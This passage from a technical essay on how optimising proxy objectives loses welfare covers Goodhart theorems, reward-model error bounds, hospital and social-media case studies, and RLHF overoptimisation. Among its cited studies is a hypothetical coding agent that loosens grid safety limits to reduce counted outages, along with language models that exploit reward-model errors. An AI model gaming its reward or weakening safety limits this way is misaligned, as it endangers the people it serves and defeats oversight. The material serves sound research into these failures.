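Lowering the floor further can make the gap arbitrarily large, even though the true benefit is strictly concave. If the true benefit were instead x + y, the same proxy would still drive y to its floor, but each unit of quiet lost would add a unit of speed, so the true benefit would stay at 0. The compactness condition fails for x + y because people would accept any amount of noise in exchange for enough speed.

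Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell said their content-ranking example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but the example can't produce an unlimited loss. The theorem assumes that raising an attribute always uses more of the resource. In the example, resource use depends on the square of each attribute, so an attribute at −3 uses as much as one at 3, and lowering diversity below zero frees no resource. The optimiser would stop at zero even without a floor, and the true benefit would never end up below 14.1.

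### What limits the loss in practice

Real floors may be high, because residents who cannot bear the noise may move away or fit better windows, which limits their loss. An optimiser may also stop early. With a floor of −10 on quiet, the loss is 1.1 units instead of 22,024 if a company raises x only to 1.

Attributes can also support one another. Suppose bored users leave the content platform, so that diversity can never be less than half of revenue. The optimiser must then keep some diversity to earn revenue. It settles at about 6.0 for revenue, 7.5 for engagement, 3.0 for diversity and 0 for well-being, and the welfare gap shrinks from 5.9 to 3.6. Theorem 2 concerns the case in which attributes only compete.

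Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe when a very capable optimiser pursues it. They kept the true reward between −1 and 1, so no loss could exceed 2. They called a result catastrophic if it fell below a threshold no higher than the value of acting with no information. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and makes a serious blackout more likely.

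Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information that the proxy must carry about the true reward. The minimum is large when safe outcomes are rare and any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable, because the proxy then has to rank many safe outcomes in case most are out of reach. In their simple example, safe outcomes are worth 1 and all others 0. If 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants an average value of at least 0.5, the proxy must carry about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes.

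For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggested a figure of millions or billions of terabytes, reasoning that describing one outcome might take terabytes. But their formula counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which is far fewer than a full description needs unless safe outcomes are extremely rare. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. A second theorem lets similar outcomes share a reward, which lowers the requirement if a group of outcomes is easier to attain than a single one.

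Marklund and colleagues also proved that limited optimisation can help. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then however few bits the designer can convey, weakly optimising some proxy within that budget does better than acting without information.

### Average error and rare responses

Developers of language models usually learn a reward from people's judgements of sample responses. They can measure the reward's average error on responses from the base model (the model before optimisation), but not its largest error over all possible responses.

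The three-line proof still works with averages. Let π(y) be the probability that a model gives response y, and π₀(y) the probability under the base model. The welfare gap is at most the average size of the error on the ideal model's responses plus its average size on the optimised model's responses. Both can be much larger than the average on the base model's responses. Let ε² be the mean squared error on the base model's responses, and define the coverage coefficient

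C(π) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y).

It equals 1 for the base model and grows as a model favours responses that the base model rarely gives. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on a model's responses is at most ε√C(π), so

welfare gap ≤ ε√C(π°) + ε√C(π*),

where π° is the ideal model and π* the optimised one.

Suppose the learned reward is wrong by 1 for a response that the base model gives once in 10,000 times, and correct for every other response. The mean squared error under the base model is 0.0001, so its square root, ε, is 0.01. If optimisation produces a model that always gives that response, the coverage coefficient is 10,000 and the average error is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, a hundred times ε.

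Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed that cleverer methods cannot avoid this loss in general. For any method that works from the learned reward and the base model, they constructed a case in which its responses are worse than those of a better model by at least ¼ε√C, where the better model's coverage coefficient is at most C and C is 16 or more. Unlike the loss from a small error in a smooth formula, this bound is proportional to the error ε, so halving the error only halves the bound.

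Huang and colleagues also analysed best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose the faulty response is worth 0 but scores 1, and all the others are worth 0.5. The faulty response is returned whenever it is drawn, which happens about 1 per cent of the time with N = 100 and 63 per cent of the time with N = 10,000, although ε is 0.01 in both cases. Their upper bound on the loss has one term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, and another that grows as ε√N. Even with the best N, the worst-case loss is of order ε to the power ⅔, which is larger than ε when ε is small. Their method based on a stricter penalty achieves a loss of ε√C, up to a constant factor.

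Two papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions under different assumptions. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* bounds the error after optimisation using the training error and a coefficient for how far the model has moved from the training data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* proves a lower bound on the loss when only the average squared error and the coverage are limited. This bound describes the worst case in a class of problems, so the loss on a particular problem may be smaller.

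Zhao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the base model can make the loss quadratic in the error again. However, the loss still depends on how well the labelled data cover the optimised model's responses. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss in terms of the variance of the error on labelled responses and a coverage factor. This factor can be unbounded if the optimised model gives responses that are almost absent from the labelled data.

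### Heavy-tailed errors

The usual penalty is the KL divergence from the base model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this penalty can fail when the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They proved that, for a heavy-tailed reward, a model can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

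Such a model behaves like the base model almost all the time but occasionally gives a response with a very high score. The table shows how far the model must diverge from the base model to give responses with errors above t with probability 100/t, which raises the average error to at least 100. Under the base model, the light-tailed error exceeds t with probability exp(−t), and the heavy-tailed error does so with probability exp(−√t).

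| Error threshold (t) | Probability of exceeding it after the change | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.94 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.099 | 982 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 9,972 |

With a light tail, the divergence stays near 100 however extreme the responses are, but with a heavy tail it shrinks towards zero as they become more extreme, so the penalty hardly discourages the change. The learned reward rises sharply, while the true benefit stays close to the base model's because nearly all the responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues called this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Society is not much worse off than with the base model, but it misses the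 gain that a correct reward would have brought.

The result shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues noted that other models also score highly and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A bounded reward prevents the problem, and the two open-source reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. They also proved that if the error and the true benefit are light-tailed and independent, and the benefit has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true benefit without limit.

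*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more severely. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, C(π). In the table, this divergence rises steeply as the responses become more extreme, so a policy can no longer shift probability to ever more extreme responses while keeping the divergence small.

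Their theorem limits how far the learned reward can rise for a given Rényi divergence. It covers tails like exp(−√t) but not power laws such as 1/t³, which fall more slowly. It also does not directly bound the welfare gap, since the true benefit can fall while the learned reward rises modestly.

### Errors that depend on the benefit

Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result for light tails assumes that the error is independent of the true benefit, which they thought unlikely in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the proxy too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

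Suppose first that the benefit and the error follow a joint normal distribution, which has light tails. If the benefit varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher values of the proxy raises the benefit without limit. For example, if the benefit has variance 4, the error has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated, each extra unit of the proxy raises the benefit by 0.8 units on average. Selection can lower the benefit when the error varies more. If the variances are instead 1 and 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the proxy overstates the benefit most where the benefit is low, and each extra unit of the proxy lowers the benefit by 0.25 units on average. Leaving out an attribute that competes with those in the proxy can produce this kind of error.

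In the heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where the benefit is small. The benefit averages 1 before selection and cannot fall below 0. If the probability of an error larger than t falls as 1/t², selecting for proxy values above 10 leaves an average benefit of about 0.01. If errors with the same tail were independent of the benefit, the average would instead return towards 1 as selection became stricter. A lighter tail lowers the average benefit further in this example, because a large error then occurs with an even smaller benefit.

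Laidlaw and colleagues obtained a guarantee that does not need independence. They assumed only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, in the situations that a base policy encounters. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under that policy,

true improvement ≥ [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)(C − 1))]/r,

where C is the coverage coefficient of the new policy, calculated over the situations it encounters and the actions it takes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the corresponding penalty strength as √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

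With a correlation of 0.8 and C = 2, raising the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.375. With C = 5, the same rise guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.375. The guarantee compares the new policy with the base policy, so it does not limit the welfare gap between the new policy and the ideal one, which may be very different from the base policy.

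## Estimating the loss in hospitals and social media feeds

All the calculations so far need the true benefit, its slope, or at least a limit on the formula's error. An analyst usually has none of these for a system that is already running, but can still estimate a welfare gap by replacing the true benefit with something measurable, such as patients' health or users' ratings of the posts they see.

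### A procedure for deployed systems

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Choose a measure of benefit, M, that is independent of what the system optimises.
2. Using one part of the data, find the permitted setting that scores highest on M. Call it θ′.
3. Score θ′ and the current setting, θ*, on data that played no part in step 2.
4. Report the difference, M(θ′) − M(θ*), with a range that reflects sampling error.

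The measure M must be independent of the specified benefit, which the system already optimises. If M were the specified benefit, the current setting would already have the highest score, and the estimated gap would be zero however large the real gap was.

For the range in step 4, it helps to score the same people under both settings and average the differences between each person's two scores. This removes the variation between people, which is often larger than the effect. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of people, which is 50 even if those 50 people gave a thousand ratings.

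Step 3 requires new data because an analyst who chooses and scores a setting on the same data will overstate the gap. Suppose the routing company surveys ten alternative plans, all exactly as good as its present one, and each survey has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The highest of the ten readings will be about 1.5 units too high on average, so the company will seem to be forgoing 1.5 units of benefit when there is no real gap. With a hundred plans, the overestimate grows to 2.5 units. A second survey of the highest-scoring plan and the present one removes this bias, because its errors don't depend on which plan scored highest in the first.

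Using new data leaves a smaller error in the other direction. The plan that scores highest in the first survey may not be the best one, so on average its result in the second survey will be a little lower than what the best plan could achieve.

More data cannot correct a measure that is a poor proxy for the true benefit. Suppose the analyst estimates the town residents' loss from their complaints. The real loss is 2 units for every hundred cars, so the five hundred cars the company sends each hour cause a loss of 10 units.

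| Residents' loss per hundred cars, as measured | Best setting by this measure | Estimated gap | Real change in benefit from moving there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (too low) | 450 cars | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| 2 (correct) | 400 cars | 1 | +1 |
| 6 (too high) | 200 cars | 9 | −3 |

When residents are quiet, the analyst's estimate is a quarter of the real gap, but the recommended change still does good. If a few residents complain very persistently, the analyst promises a gain of 9 units and the town instead loses 3. The estimated gap is therefore always relative to the chosen measure, and someone who doubts that a single true benefit exists can still accept it on those terms.

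### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to identify the patients who should get them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The industry estimated at the time that such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

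The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, who they assumed would benefit most from the programme. Predicted cost was thus the specified benefit, and the "setting" was the list of patients the software selected.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, scores and target, which outside researchers rarely get, and could link them to medical records. Their sample, from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified for the programme automatically, while those between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their own doctor, who decided whether to enrol them.

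The main independent measure was the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol.

The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but its predictions understated how ill Black patients were. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. An audit based on costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients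 in the top 5 per cent of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The error lowered the scores of Black patients relative to equally ill White patients. Because the number of automatic places was fixed, this changed who got them, much as leaving out the residents of only one street changes how traffic is divided. An error that lowered every patient's score equally would have done no harm.

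To show the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a corrected list. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the next patient in each group was equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. These figures show who would get places but do not measure the health lost by using the original list. The simulation also used patients' health as it turned out, which is not available to any software in advance, and it made swaps in one direction only.

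A second exercise is closer to the four-step procedure. The researchers trained three new predictors, each with a different target, on a random two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The table shows the share of all costs and illnesses found among the 3 per cent of patients each predictor ranked highest.

| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
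|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

If benefit is measured by the share of chronic conditions that the programme reaches, the loss from predicting cost instead of illness is 14.8 − 10.5 = 4.3 percentage points. The standard errors are 0.3 and 0.2 points, which would give a 95 per cent range of about 3.6 to 5.0 if the two errors were independent. The two groups share many patients, so the errors are probably not independent, and a paired calculation would probably narrow the range. With the same number of places, the predictor of illness reached 41 per cent more chronic conditions.

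The result reverses if the measure is total cost, and the predictor of illness does worse by 4.4 points. A hospital that ran the programme only to find expensive patients would have had no reason to change the target. Obermeyer and colleagues argued against seeing the programme that way, because the evidence shows that such programmes prevent medical crises and do not reduce overall spending.

Doctors could in principle have corrected the list, since they decided on most enrolments. The patients who joined made up 1.3 per cent of the sample and had 3.3 per cent of its active chronic conditions. Giving the same number of places to the patients with the highest predicted costs would have covered 4.7 per cent of those conditions, and giving them to the patients with the worst predicted health would have covered 7.6 per cent. The choice of target therefore accounts for 2.9 points of the 4.3-point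 shortfall. The other 1.4 points came from the rest of the enrolment process, including eligibility rules and human decisions that the researchers could not observe. Of the patients who joined, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores. The researchers credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but this difference was not statistically significant in their own test.

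The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. However, they judged the index by a health measure it was partly designed to predict, so this result is less independent than the original finding. At the time of publication the index was still experimental, and they hoped to include improvements in a later version of the product.

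The estimate's weakest assumption is that the sickest patients benefit most. The number of chronic conditions measures a patient's need, not the health that the programme adds. Some very ill patients may be beyond the help of a care manager, while some moderately ill ones may avoid a crisis because of one. Only a comparison of similar patients with and without the programme, ideally assigned at random, could show who benefits most. The estimate is still persuasive about the direction of the error, because the blood tests, blood pressure readings and illness counts all give the same result.

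### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Social media companies cannot observe how much a post benefits a reader, so many rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and viewing time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of ranking with what users said they wanted.

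The researchers recruited 806 American adults over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm of Twitter (now X) had selected for each person, covering the screen so that nobody saw them beforehand. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they reported how the author seemed to feel, how they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. The last answer was scored 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. People could take part up to four times, and they completed 1,730 surveys in total. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance.

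The engagement feed showed tweets from angrier authors than the chronological feed did, by 0.47 standard deviations. It was also more partisan and contained more hostility between political sides, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading it.

The users' stated preferences were less one-sided. Across all tweets, they preferred the engagement feed by 0.023 points on the scale from −1 to 1. The reported p-value implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.003 to 0.043. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.065 points, with a range of roughly 0.02 to 0.11. If Twitter could choose only between these two feeds and measured benefit by average stated preference, the engagement feed would be better and the estimated gap would be zero.

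The platform could also rank by stated preference directly. In an analysis they had not planned, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest, out of roughly twenty. Its average rating was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the engagement feed. The difference of about 0.37 points, or about one standard deviation, looks like a very large welfare gap.

Most of that figure could be an artefact, because the experiment used the same ratings to choose the tweets and to score them. Suppose users had no preferences and answered at random, saying yes 70 per cent of the time, "indifferent" 10 per cent and no 20 per cent. Their average rating would be 0.5, close to the real one. About fourteen of every twenty tweets would get a yes, so the ten with the highest ratings would average almost 1. Real users surely have preferences, but the experiment cannot show how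 much of the 0.37 points comes from them. To find out, researchers would have to predict preferences from one set of ratings, use the predictions to rank other tweets, and then collect new ratings. A platform would also have to predict preferences, since it ranks tweets before users rate them.

The comparison of the feeds' content suffers less from this problem, because the researchers did not select tweets for low anger or hostility. The table shows how much each feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. The last column is for a variant that subtracted half a point from any tweet expressing hostility towards the other political side.

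| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility between political sides | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Ranking by stated preference made feeds calmer than ranking by engagement, but also more one-sided. Of the three original feeds, the stated-preference feed had the most political tweets from the reader's own side and the fewest from the other. Hostility fell because readers rejected attacks on their own side, but attacks on their opponents still made up 33 per cent of political tweets, compared with 34 per cent in the engagement feed. Readers' opinions of the two sides were no better than with the engagement feed.

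The reason resembles the routing company's mistake of treating its users as the whole of society. The survey measured whether readers welcomed a tweet but left out the views of the people it attacked. Even a perfect estimate of users' preferences would omit those people.

Penalising attacks on opponents by half a point did not measurably reduce the users' benefit. The penalty was too small to move a tweet the reader wanted below one the reader didn't care about, so it only changed the order of tweets with the same rating. Attacks on opponents fell to 17 per cent of political tweets, and the average rating stayed at about 0.90. Many tweets tied for the top rating, so the users' benefit was nearly flat around its maximum, and the platform could reduce harm to others with almost no loss to users.

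These results come from a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. With a larger pool, users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger than Twitter's American users overall and more likely to be Democrats. The study covered only brief moments, while the algorithm's larger effect may be on what people learn to write when angry posts get attention. That would change the chronological feed too, so comparing the two feeds would not measure it.

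### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Clicks and ratings do not measure how a platform affects people who do not use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) estimated the monetary value of this effect for TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

Economists usually value a free service by asking how much someone would have to be paid to give it up. Bursztyn and colleagues observed that the answer combines two things. One is what the person gets from the service, and the other is how bad it is to be without it while everyone else is still there. A student might demand $50 to leave Instagram mainly because leaving alone means missing the parties that people arrange on it. To separate the two, the researchers asked American college students about three situations, each lasting four weeks:

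- The student deactivates their own account while others keep theirs.
- The student deactivates while the other participating students at their university are also being paid to do so.
- All the participating students deactivate, including the student who answers.

The students knew that the mass deactivation would go ahead at their university if the researchers recruited two thirds of its students. The payment method also encouraged honesty, because a student's answer determined whether they would accept a randomly drawn offer but not its size, so exaggerating could only lead to a worse deal. In the third situation, students could ask for money or offer to pay.

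| Average valuation for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users: payment needed to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| Users: payment needed to leave when others also leave | $40 | $36 |
| Users: amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Non-users: amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $67 | $39 |
| Share of users who are worse off because the app exists | 64% | 48% |

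By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $59 to the average user. Yet the same users would pay $28 to be rid of it if others left too. If a world without the app counts as zero, the average user is at −$28 while using it, and would lose another $59 by leaving alone, falling to −$87. Each user therefore has a good reason to stay, although users would on average be better off if everyone left. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. For Instagram, the corresponding figures are −$10 and −$57.

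The non-users' answers give the most direct estimate of an external cost, at $67 a person for TikTok. A company that maximised its users' valuations, as the usual method measures them, would leave out this cost and count users' fear of being left out as a benefit of its product.

About two thirds of the students who began the TikTok survey had used the app in the past month. With users and non-users in that proportion, the usual measure gives an average gain of about $39 a student, while the full measure gives a loss of about $41. Since switching the app off is an option, the welfare gap on the full measure is at least $41 a student over four weeks. A better-designed app might do more good than no app, which would make the gap larger. The calculation leaves out the company's income, people who earn money from their videos, and everyone outside college.

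To test whether students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone habits, the researchers ran the same survey about map and navigation apps, whose non-users miss out on less. Students valued those apps positively even when everyone would lose them, so the wording of the questions probably did not cause the negative results for TikTok and Instagram.

Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part in a possible deactivation, and many who refused cited privacy or fear of missing out. The final samples were modest, with 291 users and 304 non-users for TikTok, and 230 users but only 25 non-users for Instagram. The estimates for Instagram users therefore deserve more weight than the $39 figure for non-users. Students also put the chance that the mass deactivation would happen at only about 45 per cent.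 Those who thought it more likely gave more negative valuations, which suggests that doubt made the estimated harm too small. The dollar figures are from the working paper of October 2023. The journal version, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), also found that welfare is positive by the standard measure and negative once the effects on non-users are included.

### Clicks, stated preferences or later well-being

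The feed studies used different evidence of benefit and got different answers. Economists call choices such as clicks *revealed preferences*, because they show what someone picked when they had to give up something, if only time. Companies can record billions of them. People click in their ordinary surroundings, with no researcher watching, and have no reason to choose what looks respectable. A user who says they want more foreign news but never opens any may be mistaken about what they want.

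Clicks cannot serve as an independent measure of a system that already maximises them. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed than with the chronological one. This confirms that the algorithm did its job, as accurate cost forecasts did for the hospital software, but it is little evidence that users were better off. Clicks also record automatic reactions along with considered ones, and people can click only on what is offered, so a TikTok user who wishes everybody would leave the platform cannot express that by clicking.

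Stated preferences can express such wishes, and they give people time to think. But participants usually lose nothing by answering carelessly or insincerely, and those who rate twenty tweets in half an hour may stop reading closely. Offering real money, as Bursztyn and colleagues did, gives participants a financial reason to answer carefully and honestly. It also makes the result depend on how much money people have, so a poor student who suffers badly may offer less than a rich one who is slightly annoyed.

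Reflection does not necessarily make people more considerate. According to Milli and colleagues, Agan and colleagues had found that engagement ranking on Facebook favoured people of the user's own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this bias. On Twitter, where the groups were political, ranking by stated preference increased the bias. Users may regard favouring their own race as a lapse but favouring their own party as reasonable.

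Later well-being is the closest of the three to what most people mean by benefit. Someone may enjoy every video in an evening, say so sincerely, and still sleep badly and feel worse a month later. A follow-up survey or medical record can show the decline even if the person never connects it to the videos. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research by Braghieri and colleagues (2022) that found that the spread of social media harmed mental health, while other studies found that users placed a high value on their accounts.

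The drawback is that well-being has many causes, so the effect of a feed is hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs around 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Even an experiment of that size may miss important effects. Guess and colleagues (2023) changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political sides. As Milli and colleagues point out, such an experiment changes the feeds of some users while everyone else goes on posting for the old algorithm. It therefore cannot detect harm that arises because the algorithm changes what people post. An experiment that changed the feed for whole colleges or towns at once could detect this harm, but it would need many colleges or towns.

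For a company that must choose between two rankings this month, stated preferences are probably the best available measure, as long as it collects new ratings to score the winning ranking and also asks the people the posts affect. Well-being is a better test of whether the platform does good, and a company could check every year or so that rankings with higher ratings also leave people better off. As a compromise, some researchers have proposed inferring lasting value from whether users come back after they have had time to reflect. This costs less than a survey, but the students in the TikTok study kept coming back even though most of them would have preferred the app not to exist.

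## Estimating the loss in language models trained on human preferences

Developers of language models also start from stated preferences. They show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many such choices they fit a *reward model*, a program that gives any response a score. Most use a rule named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in which a person prefers response x to response y with probability

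σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that scores 2 points higher than the other is chosen about 88 per cent of the time. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The learned score is the specified benefit, and the language model's parameters are the settings.

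### A larger reward model in place of people

Measuring the true benefit throughout training would require asking people about new responses at every stage, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true benefit. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

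The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each of two ways of optimising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score, measured from the starting model's average, is then

best-of-n sampling: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d).

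The best-of-n curve was chosen based on results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is probably inaccurate close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The table uses the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25. The number of responses, n, follows from the formula for the divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n.

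| Responses per prompt (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

A developer who draws 22,000 responses instead of 150 loses 0.25 units of gold score. Going past the peak by a distance x lowers the score by bx², so a small overshoot does little harm, as in the town. The fall from the peak is only a lower bound on the welfare gap, as measured by the gold score, because a language model optimised on the gold score itself might do better than the best one optimised on a proxy.

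Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A penalty on the KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

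If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the average gold score would keep rising with the proxy score instead of falling. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have another distribution or depend on the responses.

### Newer models and training methods

Later work has found the same rise and fall with other methods. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found it in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

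Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Aouad and colleagues studied this question using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies from the Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each could reach by best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts.

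The peak grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of ln M. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by 40 per cent, from 2.53 to 3.55. The fitted curve also includes a constant, so the score itself may rise by a different percentage.

They derived the rule from a simple model in which gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a share p of these suit any given prompt. The best of N normal draws is about s√(2 ln N) above the mean, and staying within a KL divergence of K limits the gain to s√(2K). The gain is therefore at most

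s√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

On this account, developers should allow a KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less wastes some of the comparisons, and allowing more exposes the language model to the proxy's errors.

The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.2 per cent for one in √(ln M). Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find each peak, which a developer without a gold model cannot do. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model and did not train a new one.

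In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained new language models on creative writing using online DPO, in which the model writes two fresh responses to each prompt, a judge picks one, and training makes the winner more likely. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. Smaller judges were then trained to imitate it. Some gave a verdict immediately, while others reasoned first.

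The judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the judges that answered immediately produced the language model with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched pairs. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two thirds of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment does not show that reasoning caused the difference.

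In one run, a language model trained with a reasoning judge that had learned from the gold labels reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. A language model trained with an off-the-shelf judge that had not learned from those labels peaked lower, but was rated 542 at the step where the first had fallen to 501. In another test, a judge that agreed with the gold labels 79.2 per cent of the time trained a better language model than a later version that agreed 82.3 per cent of the time.

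Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal errors on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation. Raychev and colleagues' results suggest that developers cannot rely on this, because agreement on existing stories does not measure the judge's errors on the new stories that training produces.

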